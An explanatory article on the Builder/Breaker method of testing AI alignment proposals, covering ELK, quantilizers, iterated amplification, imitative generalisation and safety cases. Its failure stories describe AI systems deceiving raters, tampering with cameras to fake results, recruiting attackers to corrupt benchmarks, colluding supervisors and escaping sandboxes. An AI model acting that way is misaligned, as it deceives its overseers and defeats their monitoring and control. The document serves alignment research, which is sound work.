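# The Builder/Breaker game: testing AI alignment proposals by proposing and breaking them

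## What the Builder/Breaker game is and where it came from

The Builder/Breaker game is a way of doing research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, including systems far more capable than today's. The Builder makes a proposal, which consists of a method for making an AI system safe and the reasons to expect it to work. The Breaker looks for a plausible situation in which that method ends badly. If the Breaker finds one, the Builder has to repair or replace the proposal. The game takes place through argument, on paper or in conversation, before anyone trains a system, and one person can play both roles.

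A round can be very short. The Builder proposes training the AI on human approval. In this kind of training by feedback, people rate what the system produces, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what they rated highly. The Breaker replies that the ratings reflect what looked good to the raters, so the AI may learn to produce what looks good. If the AI's job is to summarise a company's accounts, for example, raters will give a summary with a mistake they can't spot the same mark as a correct one, and they might give a false but reassuring summary a higher mark.

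More careful raters would not solve the problem, as Astral Codex Ten's plain-language introduction to it, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, explains. Even if the raters never make a mistake, an AI that tells the truth and one that tells the raters what they already believe give identical answers to every question the raters grade, so the training favours neither habit. The answers differ only later, on questions where the people are wrong. The Builder therefore needs a bigger change. In *My research methodology*, the post that first described the method, Paul Christiano (2021) moves next to a family of proposals in which additional AI assistants help the raters, for instance by pointing out consequences of a plan that they had missed. The Breaker then looks for a way these proposals could fail.

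The Breaker in this exchange has shown only that the proposal, as it stands, doesn't rule out the possibility that an AI trained on approval will deceive its raters, and nobody has shown that it will.

### The rules

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, wrote the rules down in five steps. They had one particular problem in mind, that of getting an AI to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer, but the steps carry over to other proposals with little change:

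1. The Builder proposes a training method.
2. The Breaker proposes a test case, which is a hypothetical world in which the method might fail. Only the details that matter to the failure need filling in.
3. The Builder describes the well-behaved AI that the training should produce in that world.
4. The Breaker describes a badly behaved AI that the same training could produce instead.
5. The Builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail, by finding an inconsistency in it, or by arguing that the training would produce the well-behaved AI after all.

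In the accounting example's test case, the AI understands the accounts better than its raters do. The well-behaved AI writes what the accounts show, while the badly behaved one writes what a rater would conclude from them. Both earn the same marks in training, so the Builder has no difference to cite at step 5.

The Breaker wins the round, and play returns to step 1 for a new proposal. If the Builder had dealt with the scenario, the proposal would have survived and play would have returned to step 2 for a new test case. Christiano and colleagues add that in practice they often return to step 3 first and let the Builder revise the description of the well-behaved AI, sometimes using ideas from the Breaker's bad AI.

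The Breaker must describe a specific situation where the plan would fail, rather than just a general feeling that it won't work. The Builder must then explain how the plan handles that situation or propose a different plan. Neither has to be fully precise, as long as they can be more precise when asked. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician writing an informal proof that they expect could be formalised. They report that they rarely need full precision before they feel they know who will win. This makes the game fast, but it also makes the result depend on the players' judgement, since there is no referee.

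The worst-case standard gives the Breaker an advantage because one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely it is. A counterexample is plausible, roughly, if it contradicts nothing the players know about the world. The game can end when the players reach a method that appears to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or when they reach a test case that defeats every method they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

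### From a working habit to a named game

The method began as Christiano's description of his own daily work. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on the alignment of language models, according to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him. In *AMA*, an open question-and-answer thread, Christiano said he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. *My research methodology* describes that work as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. In this description, a researcher works with a stock of strategies and a stock of failure stories, and there are no named players.

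Christiano was looking only for egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct its behaviour. An AI that is merely clumsy or mistaken doesn't qualify. He at first called this an extreme and somewhat strange way for a system to fail, but commenters objected that it is what one should expect by default from strong optimisation towards almost any goal. He reworded the passage and compared the problem to writing a program that unzips files. Carelessly written software may well, by default, let a malicious file make the computer log every keystroke and send the log to a stranger. But a programmer can reasonably hope to write an unzipping program that never does this, whatever the file contains. Christiano has the same hope for AI training, and the worst-case standard depends on that hope.

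A proposal can also fail by being uncompetitive. A safe method is competitive if it is cheap enough and performs well enough that developers could use it instead of the unsafe one. Christiano and colleagues define this in terms of computation, saying the safe method should need only a small amount more than training the unsafe equivalent. Without this condition, the Builder could win by proposing something like having a thousand experts check every output, which no developer under commercial pressure would adopt. Christiano therefore drops an algorithm if he can tell a story in which it turns out to be either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.

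He worked this way instead of running experiments mostly because it was faster. It is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to find out how the algorithm behaves in practice, and a method that must work in every case can be tried on toy cases first. He put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50 per cent, and called it a gamble. He also expected the practical work that would follow to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work, even if the theory went well.

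The game has precedents. Christiano likens it to the beginnings of modern cryptography, when people told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned those stories into formal definitions of security. A footnote in the *Eliciting latent knowledge* report relates the method to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2015 "methodology of foreseeable difficulties" and lists three differences: the report's authors care more about the day-to-day process, allow stranger counterexamples, and don't claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* describes both the post and the report as high-level pictures of the basic loop of theoretical research.

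That report, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021, gave the two roles their names. ARC was then about a year old and consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*; Ajeya Cotra, the third author, worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. The purpose had shifted from describing a personal habit to teaching it. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, recommends the report as the clearest way to understand the group's research methodology and invites questions in the hope that readers could start to do the research themselves. ARC also ran a contest, mostly to find people to hire, in which strangers could play Builder by submitting proposals.

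In September 2022, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, proposed using the game to clarify concepts in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022). Deconfusion is a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2018 research update, quoted in LessWrong's *Deconfusion*, describes it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". People who play the game on alignment as a whole keep running into the same words, such as "agent", "optimization" and "values", and find that they can't judge a plan until they know what those words mean. Demski suggests playing until a vague plan in plain English survives, listing the terms in it that need a rigorous definition, then trying to define them and seeing which further confusions turn up. The game shows which concepts are worth a researcher's time. He saw this as a way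 to combine two seemingly opposed styles of work, Christiano's iteration on partial solutions and MIRI's attempt to state the problem clearly first.

Demski also loosened the rules. If the Builder claims only that a plan will probably work, an improbable counterexample doesn't necessarily defeat the plan, as long as the Builder states the assumption that makes the counterexample improbable.

In June 2023, Lauro Langosco turned the game into a training exercise. Scientists usually learn what works by repeatedly testing their ideas against reality, but researchers worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI) study something that does not exist yet. In *An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk*, Langosco (2023) offers repeated building and breaking as the best substitute he knows. He had already run an earlier version as a workshop. His rules differ from ARC's in that he tells players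 to look for one or two flaws that actually break the proposal, and not to list far-fetched or unlikely ones. Under ARC's worst-case standard, an unlikely flaw is a good reason to reject a plan. Langosco's rule suits his aim of training people, since learners gain very little from collecting objections they don't believe. The difference also means that a win for the Breaker is weaker evidence against a proposal in ARC's version than in Langosco's.

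Researchers still recommend the game. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), tsvibt advised newcomers to play it perhaps five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and to start with full proposals for safe AGI rather than components.

### Two players on the same side

Demski finds it more fruitful to treat the game as cooperative, though he grants that it can be read as a contest. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, and both are working out which kinds of proposals won't work. They take primary responsibility for different errors, which he calls false positives and false negatives.

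He doesn't say which role prevents which error, and the labels can be read either way. If "positive" means a verdict that a plan is safe, the Breaker prevents false positives, where a bad plan is accepted, by searching for situations in which the plan fails. The Builder prevents false negatives, where a good plan is discarded, by exposing objections that don't hold up and repairing the plan to meet those that do. Langosco similarly advises learners that they have to try hard to find flaws in a proposal to end up correctly optimistic about it, and try hard to find solutions to end up correctly pessimistic about AI risk.

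On the cooperative reading, the Breaker is helping to map the space of proposals. A good Breaker would therefore choose the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible, as Demski recommends, rather than just any objection that wins. This saves the Builder from returning with a near copy.

In practice, players may neglect the Builder's half of the work. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained in the comments on Demski's post that the game pushes people to take one speculative danger after another as given, until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the space of possible solutions. His example was an AI that researchers reward for approaching diamonds. Turner thinks that whether it comes to care about diamonds or about the process that gives the reward depends on details of training that experiments could illuminate today. In the Breaker arguments he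 had seen, however, people tended to conclude that ordinary reward training obviously won't work. Demski answered that the Builder can make exactly Turner's argument, and can even test a disputed assumption as the next move, though he doubted that observations of present systems carry over to much more capable ones. Turner accepted that his criticism applied to the game as he remembered people playing it, not to the idealised version.

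Demski seems to be right about the rules, since step 5 exists for this purpose. But Turner's worry still applies to how people play. If the Builder concedes too early, nobody is left to guard against losing good plans, and conceding early is easy under the worst-case standard, where even a remote possibility counts.

### Debate and the testing of finished models

AI debate sounds similar to Builder/Breaker. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge as a way of supervising or training AI. The players in Builder/Breaker are normally researchers, and they argue about a way of training AI. The Builder can propose debate as that method. Christiano and colleagues considered this proposal and concluded that, even if its other problems were solved, debate would not get an AI to report everything it knows.

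A Breaker attacks a design and the argument for it, which requires no model, while testers who attack a finished model feed it hostile inputs and watch for misbehaviour. The two methods can miss different problems. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists an adversary's worst-case prompt and a misspecified reward signal as separate reasons why a model that did well in training may act unsafely elsewhere. Testers search for the harmful prompts, and a Breaker can look for flaws in the reward signal while it is still only described in a plan.

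Much current alignment work judges methods by experiment. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that devise remedies for alignment failures such as deception. Its researchers tested the remedies on safety benchmarks, in an audit of behaviour over many turns of conversation, and on a model 4.5 times larger. Such results provide stronger evidence than any hypothetical story can, but they concern models that already exist.

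A closer relative is *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (2026), in which AI models of different makes criticise an alignment proposal in structured dialogue. Like AI debate, it uses AI critics, but they examine a design, as in Builder/Breaker. The proposal, Viral Collaborative Wisdom, draws on peace studies and treats alignment as a matter of relationship more than control. The paper presents the dialogue as a reusable way to stress-test proposals and does not claim to have validated this one.

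## The Builder's task: a proposal that states its assumptions

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski calls a plan robust if the Builder's argument for its safety rests on clearly stated assumptions that are as few and as plausible as possible, is sound at every step, and concludes with a meaningful guarantee of safety.

Suppose the Builder proposes that professional auditors rate the AI's summaries of a company's accounts, and argues that the AI will therefore learn to report honestly. This works only if the auditors notice every false statement. If the Builder doesn't state that assumption, nobody thinks to check the weakest part of the plan. Once the Builder writes it down, anyone can see that it's implausible, because auditors miss things. The Builder might then add that the auditors work in pairs, that the two never miss the same false statement, and that the AI can't guess which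 summaries they will check closely. Each addition repairs something but also gives the plan a new way to fail.

The reasoning can fail even when the assumptions are true. For instance, ten thousand honest summaries that the auditors could check don't show that the AI will be honest in those they can't check. And if the Builder concludes only that the AI will earn high marks from auditors, the argument may be sound but useless, because a deceptive AI would earn high marks too.

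Demski grants that many projects don't need a plan this good. He assumes that AI safety does, without arguing the point at length, and expects people who doubt that AI is dangerous to doubt this too.

### Few assumptions, and some to spare

Small doubts about each assumption add up. If a plan rests on five independent assumptions and the Builder is 95 per cent confident of each, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. With ten such assumptions, it is about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that all five hold, the Builder would need to be about 99 per cent confident of each.

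If the assumptions are not independent, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from 75 per cent, if they always fail separately, to 95 per cent, if they always fail together. This is the chance that the Builder's argument holds. The plan might still work by luck when an assumption fails, but the argument is then no longer a reason to expect it to. Merging the five assumptions into one long sentence does not help, because the merged assumption is only 77 per cent plausible if the five are independent.

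Redundancy does help. Demski suggests defining a plan's "safety margin" as the number of confident assumptions that can fail while a strong argument remains. His example has three assumptions (A, B and C) and three arguments for safety, each relying on a different pair. One argument survives if any single assumption fails, but none survives if two fail, so the margin is 1. If each assumption independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, any given argument has about a 90 per cent chance of holding, while the chance that at least one of the three holds is above 99 per cent.

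A plan with only one confident argument has a margin of zero, and Demski says the field would love to have even that. He also warns that people could easily inflate the number by lowering their standards. A paper might report a margin of 6 when none of its arguments is conclusive by the reader's standards. The arithmetic above has the same weakness, because it assumes that each argument establishes safety when its two assumptions hold and that the three arguments don't share an unstated assumption.

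### The method has to be affordable

Demski's five properties don't include competitiveness, but Christiano's version of the game also requires the method to be competitive. The Breaker can therefore win by showing that a developer who used the safe method would fall behind one who didn't, even without describing a disaster.

Researchers can't always settle the matter on paper. Christiano notes that if a Builder has shown that the safe method costs more by some bounded factor, it still matters a great deal whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. On a training run that would otherwise cost $100 million, the first adds $1 million and the second adds $10 billion. Researchers have to measure the factor and find out how it changes as models grow.

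One such measurement comes from OpenAI, which extended its automatic monitoring to more of its models' activity in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports the company's estimate that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, a factor of about 1.2. OpenAI evidently accepts that increase. The same report mentions significant costs and delays to research from stricter security in the environments where the company trains and tests models. In a race, a delay may matter more than the money.

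The Breaker can also describe a situation in which the Builder loses whether or not developers use the AI's model. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI learns a model of the world that predicts things people can't observe, such as what code is running on a distant computer. These predictions are valuable and have no close substitute, so developers who distrust the model and refuse to use it are not competitive. If they do use it, the AI may find a plan in which those distant computers tamper with the cameras that people rely on to judge the result.

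Whether a method is too burdensome also depends on what other developers do. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in 2026 to work on safety, and said that doing so put it at a competitive disadvantage. It argued that common standards would let companies keep developing without penalising those that take more precautions, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A Builder could use this argument to defend a burdensome method, but would have to assume that all serious developers follow the standards.

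### A worked example: quantilizers

Demski holds up the quantilizer, designed by Jessica Taylor when she was a researcher at MIRI, as an example of good Builder work. It addresses a familiar problem with AIs that maximise a score. If the score leaves out something people care about, the highest-scoring action may do terrible damage to it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

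An older remedy was the satisficer, an agent that accepts the first action that scores above some threshold. But a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its task, since that action would pass almost any threshold.

A quantilizer needs a score, such as expected profit, and a base distribution, which gives each available action a probability. This might be how likely a human trader is to take the action. The Builder also chooses a number q between 0 and 1. The q-quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, it behaves like a human trader in the best one per cent of cases, as ranked by the score. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the agent imitates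 the base distribution at q = 1 and turns into a maximiser over the actions in that distribution as q approaches 0. If human traders almost never hand their job to a maximiser, a quantilizer based on them will rarely do so either.

Taylor's guarantee is that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Write D(a) for the base probability of an action a, Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) for its hidden cost, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c(a) is, as long as it is never negative. The proof has three steps:

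1. The quantilizer discards all but a share q of the base probability and scales up the rest so that it adds to 1. An action it keeps goes from D(a) to D(a)/q, an action it discards goes to 0, and an action on the borderline lands somewhere between. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) gives Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q. The inequality keeps its direction because c(a) is not negative.
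3. Adding this up over all actions gives the quantilizer's expected cost on the left and 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost on the right.

Suppose human traders cause a crash with one action in a million. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's probability of causing a crash is at most 100 times one in a million, or one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit if all of the crash-causing action's probability falls within the most profitable one per cent. A maximiser would take that action every time if it were the single most profitable one.

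*When to use quantilization* explains why building a maximiser and subtracting points for unusual actions doesn't give the same guarantee. Such an agent still tends to settle on one fixed action, which could carry all of the hidden cost. Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest score of any strategy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

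Demski admires the result because it assumes so little about what a catastrophe is. The proof doesn't describe the catastrophe, so it covers harms that nobody thought of, and people might be able to meet its assumptions through effort.

### What the Breaker attacks

The base distribution has to be safe by a wide margin. If traders cause a crash with one action in a hundred, the bound at q = 0.01 is 1, which guarantees nothing. It is also hard to establish that the rate is as low as one in a million. One of Carey's experiments used 3,835 human demonstrations. If no demonstration in a set of that size caused a catastrophe, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,300, which would make the bound at q = 0.01 about 8 per cent. Supporting the one-in-a-million figure would take about three million demonstrations without a catastrophe.

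It is also unclear where the distribution should come from. A very accurate model of one person might predict nearly the same action every time, which leaves the quantilizer with little to choose from. A less accurate model could give dangerous actions more probability than the person would.

The bound also applies only to a single decision. Over ten thousand decisions, each with a bound of one in ten thousand, the summed bound reaches 1. The guarantee then no longer rules out a crash, though a crash isn't certain. The problem is worse when harm builds up over several steps. If a crash takes two particular actions in a row, and the quantilizer chooses them separately, the pair can be 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* applies the idea to a whole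 policy, a rule for choosing at every step, and shows that computing such a policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. The Builder can use this as a repair, but it assumes that the world moves among a finite list of states, and the Breaker can examine that assumption too.

Step 2 of the proof also fails if hidden costs can be negative, meaning that some actions are much better than their score suggests. Suppose human traders very rarely do enormous hidden good and equally rarely do enormous hidden harm. The two cancel out, so the base distribution looks harmless on average, but the quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and discard the good ones. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation of the base distribution keeps any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this as the right model for a fully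 general, autonomous task, whose effects can spread very widely, and leaves open whether any important tasks meet Taylor's conditions.

Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading scores. In Hopper, for example, the aim is to move a simulated body forward without falling, but he scored agents on how far they leaned forward. Agents trained to maximise the scores did badly at the real tasks, and the quantilizers beat them in all three games. Only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation, and only in Hopper. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory guaranteed their performance only in the pinball game, which wasn't where they did best. These results support quantilizing over maximising a bad score, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitating people.

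The most damaging attack on quantilizers may be that they give up too much performance. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they are likely to lose a significant amount of performance because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, so they are unlikely to be worth using as a safeguard. The bound shows why this is hard to fix. A developer who wants results that people would achieve once in a million attempts needs q to be about one in a million. With a base cost of one in a million, the bound is then 1. The quantilizer is a good example of a robust argument about one decision, but is much less convincing as a way to build an AI that far outperforms people.

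### Probable conclusions and vague ones

"At most one in ten thousand" is a conclusion about probability, so it would not satisfy ARC's worst-case standard, but Demski's looser rules allow it. If the Breaker suggests that a human trader might have a breakdown and try to ruin the market, the Builder has to point to the assumption that covers this, rather than simply call it unlikely. Here the assumption is that all such actions together make up no more than a millionth of the base distribution.

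The Breaker can then attack that assumption by showing that the story is one of many. A thousand stories, each with a one-in-a-million chance, together have a chance of up to one in a thousand. Demski therefore asks players to consider both how likely the Breaker's counterexample is and how many similar ones the Breaker could obviously have produced.

Turner's point about experiments applies here too. A Builder who is only 60 per cent sure of an assumption might do better to test it than to redesign the plan to work without it.

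A vague proposal avoids all these attacks. If the Builder says only that trustworthy AIs will supervise the others, the Breaker can describe a supervisor that colludes with the AI it is watching, and the Builder can answer that such a supervisor wouldn't be trustworthy. No counterexample succeeds, because the Builder never specified how to get a trustworthy supervisor. Christiano finds that failure stories become easier to tell as an algorithm gets more concrete, so when he can't think of one, he fills in more details. Demski says that neither of two well-known outlines for solving alignment as a whole is robust, since both are extremely vague and depend on conditions nobody knows how to achieve. He values them as sketches of how the parts of a robust plan might fit together.

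### Safety cases

Companies in other industries have long had to write arguments of this kind, called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This conclusion is weaker than ARC's worst-case standard demands, because the system only has to be acceptably safe, and only in that context. A safety case is also usually about a particular system, for which its developers can gather evidence, while a Builder may be defending a method that nobody has tried.

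The closest match to a Builder's argument is the UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that an AI trained through debate is safe. It starts with a top-level claim about the system and divides it into subclaims. If the subclaims don't logically imply the claim above them, the writer must add a "side-claim" explaining why they are enough, which makes gaps in the reasoning easier to see. The writer must also address "defeaters", possible reasons why the argument might fail. Finding these is the Breaker's work, although here the same people may build the argument and list its defeaters. The sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques". Writing it still gave the institute research ideas that became the basis of the alignment section of its research agenda.

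OpenAI took up the term in September 2026 in "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", a set of guidelines that covers only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

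The newspaper mostly lists measures, such as removing tasks that reward cheating from the training data, storing records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor raises an alarm. A Builder would still have to say what these measures together guarantee, and on what assumptions. For example, the automatic pause helps only if the monitor recognises the harmful action in time. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the whole programme would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would be a very large improvement on current practice.

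By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This resembles Demski's safety margin, but extra layers add to the margin only if a strong argument shows that the remaining ones would be enough. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) alone. It still depends heavily on sandboxing during research, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape, which directly tests the assumption that the sandbox can contain them.

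## The Breaker's task: a plausible story of failure

A Builder's argument can fail because an assumption is false or because the reasoning has a gap. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski therefore asks the Breaker to describe plausible situations in which an assumption is false, and situations in which every assumption holds but the outcome is still bad.

A Builder might have two auditors check the AI's summaries of a company's accounts, and assume that they never both miss the same false statement. The Breaker can argue that this assumption is implausible, because both auditors may have trained at the same firm and learned the same checklist, so they would both miss a false statement that the checklist doesn't cover. Or the Breaker can grant the assumption and describe a summary that still misleads its readers, because every sentence in it is true but it leaves out a loan that is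 about to bankrupt the company.

To deal with the missing loan, the Builder can argue in more detail from the same assumptions or write down a new one, such as that the auditors also notice omissions. The Breaker can then attack the new assumption. The Breaker needs only one gap, so it doesn't have to work out everything that follows from the Builder's assumptions.

How unlikely the Breaker's scenario can be and still count depends on what the Builder claimed. In the comments on his post, Demski imagines a Builder who says that at least one of several coin flips will come up heads, and a Breaker who answers that they might all come up tails. With ten flips, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe. With billions of flips, the chance is too small to worry about. Taken literally, ARC's worst-case standard would make the Breaker the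 winner in both cases.

### Human feedback and the hacked cameras

Most of the Breaker's skill is in inventing a situation where the algorithm fails. Christiano works through three examples in *My research methodology*, and each algorithm after the first is meant to avoid the failure described for the previous one.

He starts with an algorithm that learns from human feedback. One model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show if the AI takes certain actions. People rate the predicted videos, but not the actions themselves, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the plan whose video has the highest predicted rating.

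In Christiano's failure story, the predictive model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model can predict but people can't see or understand. The AI can use that influence to make the cameras show fictional events. These can look better than anything that could really happen, so the search selects a plan that fakes the footage. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though it is far from certain and might take a long time. He still rejects the algorithm because the story doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world.

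He tests a story like this by adding detail. Suppose people want the AI to design a new computing cluster. It changes some configuration files in a way that opens security holes nobody can spot, and it sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker corrupts the benchmarks for the cluster, and the cluster's rating goes up. Each added detail might prove implausible. If people ran the benchmarks on a separate machine unconnected to the cluster, for example, the Breaker would have to explain how the attacker reached that machine too.

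Nobody can describe a plan that people can't understand, so this part of the story is hard to supply. A commenter on the post got around this with an example in which the AI and its overseers are both less intelligent. Some very dim goblins build an AI as clever as an ordinary human and have it assemble flat-pack furniture. They award points for the furniture they see on video, and they lose track of anything that goes out of view. So the AI turns off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door, and collects the points. The goblins conclude that it can make furniture by magic. They think this will help the office next door, not realizing that the AI took its furniture.

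### Iterated amplification and knowledge that nobody can check

The next algorithm, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants. The assistants could mislead people too, so Christiano and colleagues propose training them only on tasks that can be divided repeatedly into smaller ones, until a person can check the smallest directly. AI debate uses a similar idea, and Christiano wanted a story in which every proposal of this kind fails.

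Christiano uses the story about the AI that can predict what code is running on a distant computer. That AI watches many videos and adjusts its model of the world until its predictions are accurate. Finding that model takes far more work than the AI can do while answering a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous and complicated for it to store. He therefore sees no way to divide the work among assistants. They can help with a claim that follows step by step from things people can see, but not with one whose only support is that it helped to predict millions of videos.

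Translation is an easier case to picture. Someone who has spent years with two languages can translate between them. A team who know only one of the languages can't do the job by splitting it up, however small the pieces, because no piece contains the missing knowledge.

People then have a model they can't check. They can use it and risk hacked cameras again, or not use it and fall behind developers who take that risk.

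### Imitative generalisation and the impossible simulation

Imitative generalisation is an attempt to get at that knowledge by searching only among models that people can understand. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in a labelled set of photos are on snow, while some of the huskies in an unlabelled set are on grass. An ordinary neural network may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", since this rule fits the labelled photos perfectly. People would find the rule silly, and the algorithm makes use of their judgement:

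1. The computer searches over sets of written instructions, each of which can be called z. One z might describe huskies as big fluffy dogs that look like wolves.
2. People judge how plausible z is in itself, P(z), and how likely each label y is for its photo x if z is right, P(y | x, z). Models learn to imitate these judgements, so the search doesn't have to consult a person every time.
3. The computer picks the z with the highest score, which is log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all the labelled photos.
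4. People use the winning instructions to label the new photos, and another model learns to imitate them.

If the snow rule and the description of the dog explain the labelled photos equally well, their sums are equal and their scores differ only by P(z). If people find the description 1,000 times more plausible, its score is higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9 in natural logarithms.

Christiano wants to do the same with videos of the world. Here z is a model of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, and they use it to predict the next part of a video. He hopes they could also use it to work out whether somebody is hacking the camera. Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and Christiano treats it as a family of algorithms, because it doesn't specify what a model people can understand would look like.

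In his failure story, an AI models the world as atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms. The computer that holds the video data is also made of atoms, so the AI can read the video directly from the simulated computer. It never has to learn which atoms make up a person or a camera.

The scoring rule can penalize a model for including statements that connect atoms to people, cameras and other familiar things. Let z be the model of the atoms, and let b be a set of these statements. By the rules of probability, log P(z and b) = log P(z) + log P(b | z). Adding b doesn't improve the predictions of the video, so it changes the score only by log P(b | z), which can't be above zero because no probability is above 1. If people give the statements a 10 per cent chance of being right, including them lowers the score by about 2.3 points. The search therefore drops them, although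 people need them to ask whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

When Christiano looked at the story more closely, he found it was inconsistent, so at this point the Builder had won. The simulated world has to include the computer that runs the simulation, but a computer can't run a detailed, low-level simulation of a world that contains that same computer.

Christiano then repaired the story. A real AI would have to model parts of the world roughly, at a high level, but its concepts could still be lower-level than the ones people use, or alien to them. The connecting statements would still lower the score without improving any prediction. The repaired story requires only an AI that predicts well using concepts people don't share, which is much easier to believe than one that perfectly simulates atoms. By filling in the details, Christiano learned which part of the story mattered. He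 concluded that the story could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

One reader of the post objected that people would surely notice they couldn't use the model to predict anything they cared about, and would send the AI back to search for another. This is a fair objection to the idea that people would be fooled. But another search helps only if it can find a model that predicts as well in human terms. If no such model exists, or finding it takes far more resources, people have to settle for a worse one and the method is uncompetitive. Christiano considers that a failure too, so the story still counts against the proposal, though perhaps not because of any deception.

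The Builder could instead insist that every z include the connecting statements. Barnes considers something like this, in which z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. But a wrong note doesn't necessarily make the predictions worse. In the dog example, the search could label the part that detects snow as the husky detector and do just as well on the labelled photos. Barnes hopes that people would find this label implausible once they saw that the part received no information about ears or fur. They probably would with dogs, but she is less sure that notes could help people understand everything a network knows about a subject like protein folding. Christiano's alien model would presumably be even harder to understand.

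### How plausible is plausible enough?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, liked the method but asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to make him look for another algorithm. People had raised the translation problem as an objection to iterated amplification years earlier. Shah thought the story about uncheckable knowledge was mostly the same objection, stated more clearly and generally, and asked what had changed.

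Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, so his bar is pretty low. But a plausible failure story didn't always make him drop an algorithm. He didn't think there had ever been a time when he couldn't tell one about iterated amplification, yet until mid-2017 he thought that something like it might work without too many big changes. He said it took him that long to change his mind partly because he had spent some time on applied work. He added that there is no clear line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it.

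In another exchange, Shah raised the harder problem that a Breaker could seemingly object to every algorithm on the grounds that people can't fully control what patterns of thought an AI learns or how these will work in new circumstances. Christiano replied that a story has to end with something bad happening, and that "The algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened" is only where he starts. He considers a story plausible if there is a plausible way to fill in all the details. He usually begins by saying what kind of model the training produced, which has to do well in training and cause a disaster afterwards. Then he tests the story by looking for a different model that would do even better in training or be easier to find through training. If he finds one, he revises the story.

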